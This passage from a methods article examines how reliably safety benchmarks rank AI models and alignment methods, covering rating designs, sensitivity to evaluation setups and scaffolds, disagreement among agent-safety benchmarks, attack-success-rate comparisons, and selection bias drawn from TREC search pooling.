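where $\sigma_{ms}^2$ is the variance from models suiting particular scaffolds and $n_s$ the number of scaffolds. Even unlimited tasks would raise the coefficient by at most 0.097 on any of the nine benchmarks. The lowest value, 0.148, belongs to Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing that already has 300 tasks, and unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.153. By the same formula, doubling the number of scaffolds would raise that limit to about 0.27.

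Spreading tasks over different benchmarks helped more. With the same total number of tasks, using all nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected coefficient for ranking models from about 0.44 to 0.75. Hardy and colleagues estimate that 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a coefficient of about 0.71 for $8,144, while the full set of evaluations cost more than $47,000. The gain from using more benchmarks applies to claims about agent tasks in general. Similarly, for testing whether a method makes models safer in general, a few dozen prompts from each of several datasets are better than several hundred from one.

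The individual figures are rough because most benchmarks had results for only two scaffolds, and none had more than three. For Online-Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between two scaffolds was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. Hardy and colleagues also warn that closely matched models lower the coefficient whatever the quality of the benchmark, so 0.148 partly reflects how closely matched the models on the leaderboard are.

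A safety evaluation can be used to rank trained models or the alignment methods that produced them, and its reliability differs between the two. Suppose a researcher trains one model with method A and one with method B, then tests both on 600 prompts with a perfect judge. In squared points, the variance is 8 between methods, 9 between runs of the same method (a standard deviation of 3 points) and 0.99 from the prompts. The reliability coefficient is the share of this variance that counts as signal. For ranking the two models, variation between runs is signal, so the coefficient is (8 + 9)/(8 + 9 + 0.99), or 0.95. For ranking the methods, that variation is noise, so the coefficient is 8/(8 + 9 + 0.99), or 0.44. Unlimited prompts would raise it only to 0.47, because they don't reduce the variance between runs.

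### Six hundred ratings for A and B

To compare designs for a single pair of methods, the researcher can skip the coefficient and project the standard error of the gap:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_D^2}{n_i} + \frac{2\sigma_J^2}{n_j} + \frac{2\sigma_T^2}{n_r}}$$

Here $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance of the paired difference on single prompts (0.1184 in the example), $\sigma_J$ is how much a judge's favoritism typically shifts one method's failure rate, and $\sigma_T$ is the spread between training runs. The last two terms are doubled because both methods contribute to the gap. If $\sigma_J$ is 2 points and $\sigma_T$ is 3 points, favoritism typically shifts the gap by 2.8 points, more than the 2 points in the earlier comparison of rating designs.

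With 600 ratings per method, and the same judges scoring both methods, five designs compare as follows:

| Prompts | Judges | Runs per method | Standard error of the gap | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 1 | 5.3 points | 78% |
| 200 | 3 | 1 | 5.2 points | 78% |
| 200 | 1 | 3 | 4.5 points | 81% |
| 100 | 2 | 3 | 4.7 points | 80% |
| 600, shared out | 3 | 3 | 3.3 points | 89% |

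In the first four designs, every judge scores every run's answer to every prompt. Increasing the runs from one to three is worth losing two thirds of the prompts, but also adding a second judge is not, because that leaves only 100 prompts.

The last design avoids the trade-off by using each prompt only once per method. The first run of each method answers 200 of the prompts, the second run another 200 and the third run the rest. The three judges split each batch, but both methods' answers to a prompt still go to the same judge. The average then covers all 600 prompts, all three judges and all three runs.

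The formula slightly overstates the standard errors of the designs with fewer prompts, because it divides the prompt term only by the number of prompts. Part of that term is noise from sampling the answers, which shrinks when several runs answer the same prompt. If sampling accounts for 0.04 of the 0.1184, as in the earlier example, the standard errors of the third and fourth designs fall to 4.3 and 4.4 points. Models from different runs may also fail on different prompts, which would reduce these errors a little further. Neither correction is likely to close the gap to the last design.

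Dividing the prompts among judges suits the main evaluation but not the pilot. If each judge sees different prompts, a judge who seems to favor method A may have received prompts on which A does well. When all judges score the same answers, the researcher can see favoritism directly.

Even then, a small pilot measures $\sigma_J$ poorly. With two methods and three judges, an estimate of 2 points has a 95% interval from 1.0 to 12.6 points, before allowing for noise from the prompts. Five methods with the same three judges narrow the interval to between 1.4 and 3.8 points. The projection is therefore worth repeating with values from both ends of the interval. If $\sigma_J$ were 4 points, for example, the standard error would be 5.8 points with 100 prompts and two judges, which is better than 6.6 points with 200 prompts and one judge. Sharing out the prompts among judges would still be best,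 at 4.3 points. In Messing's simulations, too, the projections reliably identified the most useful change to a design, which is easier than predicting its exact standard error.

Equal numbers of ratings don't mean equal costs, because a training run usually costs far more than a rating. Let $c_T$ be the cost of training one model with each method, and $c_I$ the cost of one prompt with both answers and their scores. The best number of prompts per run is then

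$$\sqrt{\frac{c_T}{c_I}\cdot\frac{\sigma_D^2}{2\sigma_T^2}}$$

If training the two models costs as much as 1,000 prompts, this gives about 260 prompts per run. The last design in the table is close to that, with 200 per run, and costs as much as 3,600 prompts in total. Spending the same amount on a single run of each method would leave enough for 2,600 prompts, but the standard error would be 4.6 points instead of 3.3, even with the same three judges. If training costs as much as 10,000 prompts, the best number rises to about 810 per run.

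A researcher who can afford only one run of each method stays below the 83% ceiling for a single run, however many ratings they buy. The money is then better spent on comparing the two trained models well, and the paper should claim only that one model is safer than the other.

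## Checking that the ranking survives a change of evaluation setup

The evaluation setup consists of the choices that usually stay the same throughout an evaluation, however a researcher divides the budget between prompts, judges and training runs. They include the wording of the instructions around each prompt, how randomly the model picks its words, the rule that turns an answer into a score, the software that runs the test and, if the model works as an agent, the scaffold.

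A ranking can be repeatable within one evaluation setup and still reverse in another. Suppose method A fails on 10% of prompts and method B on 14% when the model receives each prompt on its own, but A fails on 12% and B on 9% when an extra sentence tells the model to be careful. With 2,000 prompts in either setup, two halves of the set would rarely give different orders. Splitting the prompts from one setup therefore cannot reveal that the ranking depends on the setup, or that a training run was unrepresentative.

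### Counting reversals across setups

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, propose a measure that works for any pair of models or methods. It leads to the following check:

1. Before scoring anything, list the setups that a competent researcher could have chosen, with a source for each choice, such as the benchmark's original paper or the default in a common software package.
2. Run both methods under every setup on the same prompts.
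3. Count the setups in which each method has the better score.
4. Divide the smaller count by the number of setups.

If A does better in $N_A$ of $N$ setups and B does better in $N_B$, the share of setups that reverse the majority order is $\min(N_A, N_B)/N$. For example, if A does better in 9 of 12 setups, B does better in 2, and they tie in one, the share is 2/12, or 17%. It can't exceed 50%. Zhang's comparison of 12 judge prompts was a check of this kind, but it varied only the judge's wording.

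The list of setups, like the rules for excluding prompts, has to be written before anyone sees the results, because otherwise the results can influence it. Even then, 17% is not the probability that the order is wrong, since nobody drew the setups at random. For example, three nearly identical templates that favor B would add three to B's count.

Some reversals are only noise, because the formula counts a setup against the majority however small the gap is. In the running example, with one sampled answer per prompt, the gap on a fixed set of 100 prompts has a standard deviation of 2 points. If A leads by 1 point on average on those prompts and the setup makes no difference, B will still come out ahead in about 31% of setups. If A leads by 4 points, that happens in about 2%. It therefore helps to report the gap and its standard error for every setup, and to repeat one setup several times to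 see how many reversals chance alone produces.

Software faults can cause reversals too. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) describes a scoring program that sometimes mistook the pronoun "I" for an answer option. The measured gap between two agent frameworks fell from 48 points to 15 after the program was fixed. Li and colleagues corrected eight errors in an early version of their code, including one that cut the test question off the end of long prompts, and some scores moved by as much as 51 points. Reading a few dozen complete prompts and answers from each setup takes little time and can help catch such faults.

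Some changes of setup don't require new answers from the models. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of small language models, changed only how it handled answers that the judge had marked as ambiguous. Switching to other reasonable ways of handling them, such as leaving them out, substantially changed the order of the models on three benchmarks, including HarmBench. The order hardly changed on Simple Safety Tests, which produced fewer ambiguous answers.

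### Three models in up to 48 setups

Li and colleagues applied their measure to Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used five benchmarks with about 295 items each. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test for social bias, ToxiGen covers implicit hate speech, and XSTest measures needless refusals.

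The setups combined four prompt templates, three levels of randomness, zero, three or five worked examples, and two scoring rules. One rule extracts the answer from the text the model writes. The other picks the listed answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, so the level of randomness doesn't matter. This gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 setups with written answers and 4 × 3 = 12 with probabilities, or 48 in total. CrowS-Pairs works only with the 12 probability setups.

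The table gives the share of setups that reversed the majority order, for whichever pair of models had the highest share:

| Benchmark | All setups | Written answers only | Probabilities only | Orders seen, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 47.9% | 36.1% | 0% | 5 |
| BBQ | 43.8% | 25.0% | 8.3% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | 35.4% | 36.1% | 41.7% | 5 |
| XSTest | 29.2% | 36.1% | 16.7% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 25.0% | – | 25.0% | 3 |

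On TruthfulQA, 23 of the 48 setups gave the opposite order for that pair from the majority, which is nearly an even split. All six possible orders of the three models appeared on XSTest, but an order counts even if it appears in only one setup, and one of the six appeared only with the most random sampling. The average Kendall's tau between the orders from two setups is more informative. It was 0.05 on TruthfulQA and between 0.13 and 0.16 on BBQ, ToxiGen and XSTest, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

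Part of this instability comes from mixing two scoring rules that measure different things. Scoring by probabilities alone gave the same TruthfulQA order in all 12 setups. But on ToxiGen and XSTest, the highest share was at least as high for written answers alone as for the full mix, so changing the template, the randomness and the worked examples was enough to reorder the models.

The models' average scores across the setups were also close. The best and worst differed by only 3 to 9 points on every benchmark except CrowS-Pairs, while Qwen's score on TruthfulQA ranged from 14% to 69% depending on the setup. Larger models may be steadier on some tests. Li and colleagues repeated four setups with 32-billion-parameter Qwen and 34-billion-parameter Yi models. On XSTest, the range of Qwen's scores shrank from 35 points to 7 and Yi's from 14 to 2, but on TruthfulQA and BBQ both models' scores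 still varied by at least 27 points.

Each benchmark had only one set of items, so Li and colleagues checked whether the choice of items affected the ranking on TruthfulQA. They drew three random subsets, each with 80% of the items, and compared the rankings in four of the setups. Within each setup, all three subsets gave the same order, apart from one tie, but the four setups produced three different orders. The ranking therefore held across subsets but changed with the setup, although any two subsets shared about 80% of their items and so were likely to agree.

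The figures may not carry over to alignment methods. None of the five benchmarks tests jailbreaks or agents, and three models from different companies may differ more in how they respond to a template than three fine-tuned versions of one base model would. But a method that trains on one prompt format could have an advantage on tests that use it.

Describing the setup in a paper doesn't always make the score reproducible. Li and colleagues ran the same Qwen model on TruthfulQA with the same nominal settings in three widely used software packages, and it scored 46.0%, 61.7% and 67.7%. The packages present and score the answer options differently, and may also have drawn different questions. A researcher who copies an older method's score from another paper and tests only the new method may be measuring a difference between packages.

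### Scaffolds and answer formats

Gringras tested six models on BBQ, TruthfulQA, a test of needless and missing refusals, and a test of sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user's opinion). The models answered directly or inside one of three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored answers in total. One scaffold let the model reason in steps with simple tools, and another added a critic that reviewed the answer. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into parts, sent them to separate model calls, and combined the results.

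The step-by-step and critic scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, and map-reduce lowered it by 7.3. Map-reduce also changed the ranking, because its effect differed greatly between models. On the sycophancy test, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. Over all four benchmarks, Llama 4 had the lowest score of the five models with complete results when they answered directly, and the second highest under map-reduce. Four of the ten pairs of models changed order, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.2, although three of the models were within 1.4 points of one another under map-reduce.

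Map-reduce changed the test as well as the agent, because the separate calls usually left out the answer options for multiple-choice questions. Gringras restored the options for 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. This recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models, but none of Llama 4's smaller loss.

Answer format can also change which model comes first. On 70 sycophancy questions with answer options, GPT-5.2 resisted the user's opinion 57% of the time, compared with 42% for Opus 4.6. Without the options, Opus led 75% to 60%. With so few questions, each gap has a standard error of up to about 8 points, so either lead could be due to chance, but the 30-point swing between them is less likely to be. The scoring also changed with the format, because a judge model graded the open answers.

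Gringras also estimated a generalizability coefficient for a composite safety score, the average over benchmarks and scaffolds. It describes how well the ranking of five models would carry over to other benchmarks and other scaffolds. The estimate was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. Using the earlier conversion to Kendall's tau:

| Coefficient | Tau with the true order | Pairs in the wrong order |
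|---|---|---|
| 0 (lower limit) | 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 (estimate) | 0.33 | 33% |
| 0.88 (upper limit) | 0.77 | 11% |

The composite ranking could therefore be no better than a random order, or it could be good enough for many purposes, so the result gives a developer no basis for using the ranking to decide on a release. Five models are too few for a precise estimate, and the estimate also depends heavily on which tests and records are included. It rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy test and falls to 0.00 with the records that Gringras excluded as faulty.

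The largest share of the variance, about 59%, came from models doing better on some benchmarks than on others. Whether this variance is noise depends on the claim, as it did on the agent leaderboard. A developer who cares about bias and sycophancy separately can rank the models on each.

### Consistent benchmarks that disagree

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined whether one agent-safety benchmark can replace another for ranking models. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if a record of an agent's actions shows unsafe behavior. InjecAgent tests whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks for a user.

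To find out how much each ranking depended on the choice of items, they calculated its split-half consistency. They split a benchmark's items at random into halves, as for a swap rate, but calculated the correlation $r$ between the models' scores on the two halves instead of counting reversals. They averaged this over 50 splits. To correct for the halved length, they then applied the Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates the correlation between two full-length sets:

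$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

AgentHarm, for example, had a correlation of 0.93 between halves, which gives a corrected value of 1.86/1.93, or 0.96. The corrected values for all three benchmarks were between 0.96 and 0.99. AgentHarm reached 0.96 with only 44 tasks, partly because the models differed so much. Large differences between models raise split-half consistency, just as they raise the generalizability coefficient.

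R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm ranked the models very differently. The rank correlation was 0.30 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, 0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. If two benchmarks with a consistency of 0.96 measured the same property, their scores should correlate at about 0.96. The choice of items therefore can't explain the disagreement. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models, but on R-Judge it recognized only 4% of harmless records as harmless, the lowest share of any model.

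*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found a similar lack of agreement among four benchmarks' rankings of 12 models. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.10, while four unrelated rankings would average 0.25.

Wang and colleagues point out that disagreement between the benchmarks doesn't make any of them invalid, since they test different behaviors. High consistency doesn't make a benchmark valid either. R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct (precision) with the share of unsafe records the model catches (recall). Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 × 1/(0.527 + 1), or 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models scored. The program would score about the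 same on any large half of the records, although it cannot tell safe records from unsafe ones. AgentHarm has a different weakness, as it counts a harmful task as safe if the agent attempts it and fails.

A comparison of a few methods can't show whether two benchmarks agree. With their first seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety, but the correlation disappeared with 18 models. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

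### When attack success rates are comparable

Many safety papers report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack gets the model to comply. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) argues that these rates often don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. It gives two conditions for a meaningful comparison, neither of which a significance test checks: the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and they must be valid measurements of those quantities.

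One example from Chouldechova and colleagues is a published comparison in which a new attack succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. The new attack got 392 answers to each request and counted as successful if the most promising one was harmful, while the older attack got only one answer. If a model complies with a request 1% of the time, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave a Llama 2 model harmful requests without any attack, repeating each 50 times with very random sampling, and got at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests.

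The number of tries per prompt can reverse the ranking of two alignment methods, even with no measurement error. Suppose method A fails half the time on 20% of prompts and never on the rest, while method B always fails on 14% of prompts and never on the rest. With one try per prompt, A fails on 10% and B on 14%. With ten tries, A fails at least once on nearly 20%, while B still fails on 14%. A is therefore safer if users ask once and B is safer if they keep asking, so the researcher has to decide which kind of user the claim is about.

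Even when both methods get the same number of tries, a judge that favors one of them or poorly chosen prompts can make the rates invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of supposedly harmful requests that included a question about how to use adult dating apps. A method that answers it would look less safe than one that refuses.

### One standard setup or several

The strongest reason to fix one setup is that everyone then measures the same thing, which makes results from different papers easier to compare and gives researchers fewer opportunities to choose a setup that favors their own method. A fixed setup also suits a developer who already knows how users will reach the model, since the ranking in other setups doesn't matter in that case. But if a standard setup happens to favor the worse method, every paper that uses it will repeat the same mistake, and researchers may gradually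 adapt their methods to the standard.

Averaging over several setups suits a broader claim, such as that A is safer than B across the usual prompt templates. Suppose A leads by 4 points on average, but the lead varies between setups with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 600 prompts in one setup, a perfect judge and no variation between training runs, the measured lead has a standard error of 3.3 points and an 89% chance of favoring A. Dividing the same 600 prompts among four setups lowers the standard error to 2.1 points and raises the chance to 97%. Both methods still need to answer each prompt in the same setup.

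The average is less useful when the setups measure different things. An equal average of direct and map-reduce scores doesn't match how anyone uses a model, and it would hide that Opus lost points on sycophancy where Llama gained them. A reliable average can also require many setups. Gringras projected that even eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks would raise the coefficient for the composite score only to 0.51.

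A sensible compromise is to fix the choices that define the claim, such as the scaffold, the number of tries and what counts as harmful, and vary those that shouldn't matter, such as the template's wording. If the claim covers both chatbots and agents, each needs its own ranking.

Varying one choice at a time can miss reversals that appear only when two choices change together. Testing every combination takes many runs, but a random sample of combinations is usually enough to show whether the ranking is fragile. If 12 of 48 setups reverse the order of two methods, a random sample of 12 setups will include at least one of those 12 98% of the time.

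## Checking for bias when the test set was built from the same systems

A ranking that holds under every reasonable template and scoring rule can still be wrong because of how the prompts were selected. Benchmark builders often try candidate prompts on existing models and keep the ones that some of those models fail. This makes the test harder for every model, especially for those used in the selection. Search researchers have studied a similar problem since the 1990s, because they build test collections from the output of the systems they want to compare.

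### Pooling

TREC chooses the documents that its assessors judge by pooling, which works as follows:

1. Each team runs its systems on the topics and submits ranked lists of documents.
2. For each topic, the organizers take the top documents, typically the first 100, from every contributing run and remove duplicates. The result is the pool.
3. An assessor judges every document in the pool without knowing which system returned it.
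4. Every document outside the pool counts as irrelevant.

Seventy-one runs contributed to the pools for the eighth TREC in 1999. In *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) report a total of 86,830 judged documents. That is about 1,740 per topic, or 0.3% of the collection.

*Test Collection Diagnosis and Treatment* (Soboroff, 2010) acknowledges that the assumption in the last step is false. The assumption does little harm if the pool is deep and the contributing runs are good and varied. Otherwise, it can penalize a later system for finding relevant documents that the earlier systems missed.

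Suppose a topic has three relevant documents, but only two of them are in the pool. An old system returns those two in first and second place and doesn't return the third, so its average precision is 1. A new system returns the one missing from the pool first, followed by the other two. Its first document counts as irrelevant, so its average precision is (1/2 + 2/3)/2, or 0.58. With complete judgments, the new system would score 1 and the old one (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.67.

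### Leaving out a run or a team

Zobel measured this penalty in 1998 by rescoring each contributing run as if it had not contributed, leaving out the relevant documents that only that run had added to the pool. Soboroff reports that the average run lost 2.2% of its score on the third TREC and 0.5% on the fifth. The losses were much larger on topics with many relevant documents.

Removing a single run makes the test too easy, because a team's runs are often the same system with different settings. If two runs from one team both return a relevant document that no other team found, the document stays in the pool when either run is removed. A new system would have no similar run in the pool to keep its documents there. The stricter test therefore removes every document that only that team contributed. On the eighth TREC, this lowered the average run's score by 0.78%. The largest drop, 9.9%, was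 for a manual run, in which a person helped with the search. No automatic run dropped by more than 3.85%. Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007) note in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* that a change of assessors or topics can shift scores by about as much as the average losses on these early collections.

The first large Arabic collection did worse. Ten teams contributed to it in 2001, and 9 of the 28 runs lost more than 10%. On 7 of the 25 topics, a single team had found more than half of the relevant documents. A second Arabic collection passed the test a year later, with only one run losing more than 5%. By then the teams had better systems, but they also shared dictionaries and translation tools, which may have made their results more alike. The test can't distinguish a pool that contains nearly all the relevant documents from one whose contributors all missed the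 same ones.

### A collection built with fewer judgments

For its 2017 Common Core collection, with 1.8 million news articles and 50 topics, TREC tried to reduce the number of judgments with a bandit method, which picks each new document to judge from the run with the best record of relevant documents so far. Voorhees (2018), in *On Building Fair and Reusable Test Collections using Bandit Techniques*, found the collection less reusable than hoped. A large share of the known relevant documents had each been retrieved by only one team, so a team that hadn't taken part could have lost credit for relevant documents that only it retrieved. On 21 topics, more than a third of the judged documents were relevant, which suggests that many other relevant documents remained unjudged.

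The method could be unfair even to contributors. Voorhees, in *Building Reusable Test Collections*, describes a topic on which one run had 98 relevant documents in its top 100. The method kept returning to that run, which supplied a third of the relevant documents it selected. Voorhees compared the method with a partly random sample of the same size, about 300 judgments per topic:

| Judgments | Score | Tau with the full collection's order | Largest fall of any run |
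|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Precision over ten documents | 0.937 | 11 places |
| Sample | Precision over ten documents | 0.999 | 1 place |
| Bandit | MAP | 0.980 | 2 places |
| Sample | MAP | 0.961 | 7 places |

Neither method was better on both scores, but the 11-place fall supports her point that the aim is an unbiased set of relevant documents, not the largest possible one. Similarly, searching for as many safety failures as possible is useful for repairing a model, but the resulting prompts may be a poor basis for ranking it against others.

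### A bias that every contributor shares

Buckley and colleagues found a more serious problem in AQUAINT, a 2005 collection of about a million news articles. Fifty varied runs each contributed their top 55 documents per topic, and the organizers expected a good pool. One run, from the company Sabir Research, had built its queries from documents that assessors had judged relevant to the same topics in an older collection. Its score was only average, but it found 405 relevant documents that no other run contributed. If those documents had been missing from the pool, the run's MAP would have fallen by almost a quarter, from 0.266 to 0.202.

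This happened because most systems rank documents containing the topic's title words first. AQUAINT had about twice as many documents as the older collection, so it had more of these, and they crowded others out of the pool. An average title word appeared in 72% of AQUAINT's known relevant documents, compared with 59% of those in the older collection for the same topics. It appeared in 53% of the documents that only the Sabir run had found.

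Two TREC collections of 25 million web pages probably have the same bias, since an average title word appeared in about 90% of their known relevant documents. Yet leaving out a team in the 2005 collection lowered scores by an average of only 3.9%, because nearly all the runs searched for title words. Buckley and colleagues call their evidence here circumstantial, because no contributing run searched differently enough to expose the bias. Soboroff (2007) adds some support from 2006, when the systems ranked somewhat differently using judgments of a random sample than using the pool.

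Systems that contributed to the test set can still be compared with one another. The test set is biased against new systems, so published claims that a new system beats the contributors are usually right, but the same bias may make a good new method wrongly appear to be worse.

### Old pools and neural systems

Neural search systems match meaning as well as exact words, so many researchers expected old pools to be biased against them. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin tested this on the 1999 collection with three neural runs and two keyword-based ones. They pooled the top 50 documents from these and from 52 old runs that had not contributed in 1999, and TREC assessors judged the 3,842 documents that were new. Only 158 were relevant, and 18 topics had no new relevant documents. With these judgments added, the ranking of all 134 runs by MAP had a tau of 0.993 with the original ranking, which means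 that about 30 of the 8,911 pairs of runs were reversed.

Only 7% of the pairs used to compute this tau include a new run, so the new runs' own ranks are more informative. Two of the three neural runs moved up one place, from 52nd to 51st and from 85th to 84th, and the third stayed 96th. A run can move much further even when tau is high. In a COVID-19 collection that Voorhees describes, the ranking after a second round of judgments had a tau of 0.945 with the ranking after the first, but one run moved 33 places.

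The neural runs were also fairly weak. Two scored below a standard keyword search, and none had been trained on this collection. Voorhees and colleagues accept that a better system might find more unknown relevant documents. But they think the collection is unlikely to score such a system unfairly, because the system would have to rank many of those documents above most of the known ones.

Much of the 1999 pool's quality came from human effort. Manual runs alone contributed 1,131 of its 4,728 relevant documents, and new pools built from the neural runs and unused automatic runs recovered fewer than 100 of these.

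### When a pool can be reused

The table lists five collections, with figures from Buckley and colleagues:

| Collection | Documents | Judged documents that were relevant | Average loss without own team | Reusable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-8 news | 0.5 million | 5.4% | 0.8% | Yes |
| TREC-8 small web | 0.25 million | 4.8% | 1.8% | Probably |
| AQUAINT | 1 million | 17.4% | 3.2% | Not for every system |
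| Terabyte 2004 | 25 million | 18.3% | 9.6% | Doubtful |
| Terabyte 2005 | 25 million | 23.0% | 3.9% | Doubtful |

The share of judged documents that are relevant is a better warning sign here than the average loss. If nearly a quarter of the pool is relevant, the assessors probably stopped long before the relevant documents ran out. For the small web collection, Buckley and colleagues searched for missing relevant documents with a run like Sabir's and found fewer than one per topic. By contrast, Voorhees, Craswell and Lin (2022) conclude in *Too Many Relevants* that a much larger collection from 2021 is not reusable, because the judgment budget ran out before assessors had seen an adequate sample of the relevant documents.

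*Understanding and Predicting Characteristics of Test Collections in Information Retrieval* (Rahman, Kutlu and Lease, 2020) rebuilt old pools with fewer teams. To reach a correlation of 0.9 with the original ranking, on a version of tau that gives more weight to the top ranks, collections of half a million documents needed about 20% of their teams, while collections of 52 million needed about 90%. The difference is smaller in absolute numbers (8 and 9 teams for the smaller collections, 12 and 8 for the larger ones) because far fewer teams took part in the later evaluations. On the one collection where the number of topics was varied, deeper pools were more reusable, but going from 50 to 249 topics didn't help, since adding items can't correct a bias in how every item was built.

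### Filling the gaps with a model

When a new system returns documents that nobody has judged, a language model can judge them. Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections*, tested this on two collections in which users ask a series of related questions. For each system in turn, they removed the judgments that only that system had contributed and had a model replace them. With GPT-3.5, the more judgments were missing, the further the system's rank moved from its original position.

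The likely reason is that GPT-3.5 judges more leniently than people do. This favored the new system, because GPT-3.5 judged mostly that system's documents, while human assessors had judged the other systems' documents. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues therefore advise having GPT-3.5 judge the whole pool again instead of only the gaps. When it did, the ranking had a tau of 0.86 with the human ranking on one collection and 0.90 on the other.

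When Llama 3.1 filled the gaps, the new system's rank changed much less. That result needs repeating before anyone relies on it, because with a single example in its prompt, the model agreed with human labels hardly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.02 to 0.06, against about 0.24 for GPT-3.5).

Safety leaderboards run the same risk if last year's judge scored the old methods and this year's judge scores a new one. This year's judge then has to rescore the old answers, which is possible only if someone saved them.

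### Prompts that certain models failed

A safety test built from other models' failures resembles a pooled search collection, but is biased in the opposite direction. Contributing to the pool helps a search system, whereas contributing to the safety test hurts an alignment method because the test then includes that method's own failures. A new search system's win on a biased collection is usually trustworthy because the bias works against it, but a new alignment method starts with an advantage, so its win may come from the bias.

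Suppose methods A, B and C each fail on 20% of prompts, independently of one another. A benchmark builder tries 1,000 candidate prompts on A and B and keeps those that at least one of them fails. A fails on 200, B fails on 200 and both fail on 40, so the builder keeps 360 prompts. On these, A and B each have a failure rate of 200/360, or 56%. C still fails on 20%, because its failures are independent of A's and B's. C would look safer than A and B even if it failed on half of all prompts.

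Real methods tend to fail on the same prompts, which shrinks the effect. To see by how much, suppose that some prompts are too hard for any method and that the remaining failures are independent, with every method still failing on 20% overall:

| Prompts too hard for any method | Correlation between two methods' failures | A and B fail | C fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 56% | 20% |
| 10% | 0.44 | 69% | 42% |
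| 15% | 0.71 | 81% | 63% |
| 20% | 1 | 100% | 100% |

Even with a correlation as high as 0.71, C appears 18 points safer than two methods that are just as safe. The bias also depends on which methods resemble each other. If C started from the same base model as A, it would probably share more of A's failures than a method built on another model would, and lose part of its apparent advantage.

The comparison between A and B remains fair, like a comparison between two systems in the same pool. At the running example's original rates, 100 candidates would yield 18 prompts that A or B failed. A would fail 10 of these and B would fail 14. This set still includes every prompt that only one method fails (8 for B and 4 for A), so the exact test gives the same p-value as before. But if the builder had kept only A's failures, A would fail all 10 prompts and B would fail 6, which reverses the order.

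These figures assume that a method fails again on any prompt it failed during the selection. With random sampling, some of those failures were due to chance. In the example with three equally safe methods and independent failures, suppose that a failure recurs 70% of the time when the model answers again. New answers would then lower the failure rate of A and B on the 360 prompts from 56% to 42%. Researchers should therefore never reuse the answers that led to the selection, although new answers remove only part of the bias.

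The closest measurements come from tests of language understanding, and there seems to be no comparable one for a safety benchmark. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used each of 18 models to filter four datasets. For each model, they trained simple classifiers on its internal representations and removed the examples that the classifiers got right. The ranking of the 18 models depended on which one was used as the filter. Models fine-tuned from the same base model as the filter did much worse than they otherwise would have. Smaller experiments on two datasets that people had written to defeat particular models also showed signs of the same bias.

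Part of the reordering was noise. On one dataset, most models got 80% to 90% of the full set right, but none exceeded 45% on the examples that remained after the strongest filter. These lower scores were so close together that a few answers could change a model's rank.

Phang and colleagues also found that filtering kept a disproportionate share of the examples on which human annotators disagreed. Selecting prompts that a system failed can likewise collect the judge's mistakes. If A fails on 10% of prompts, and the judge flags all of those plus 5% of A's harmless answers, about 31% of the flagged prompts are false alarms. The same judge may well repeat these mistakes in the final evaluation.

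Selecting difficult items becomes a problem when the failures of only some of the compared methods determine what counts as difficult. Difficulty alone is not harmful. *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025) reports that a deliberately difficult set of texts separated models better than random texts did, and ranked them more like the full set. A builder can avoid the problem by selecting prompts with models that are not in the comparison. If all the methods start from one base model, that model's failures before any safety training are a reasonable basis for selection, because every method is related to it in the same way.

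### Judges related to the contestants

A similar circle arises when the judge shares a model with a contestant. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, studied this in search, where language models now both rank documents and judge the rankings. They compared model-based rankers with a ranking they had sorted by the human relevance judgments, and with versions of it that contained deliberate errors. These are some of the nDCG scores over the first ten documents for 43 queries from 2019:

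| Ranking | Human judgments | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted by the human judgments | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Ranker using Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| RankT5, a smaller trained ranker | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Keyword search | 0.506 | 0.712 |

The Gemini judge put every model-based ranker above the sorted ranking. Across all 14 rankings, the tau between its order and the human order was only 0.08. For the sorted ranking and its damaged versions alone, tau was 0.60, so the judge agreed much more closely with the human order when comparing rankings that no model had produced.

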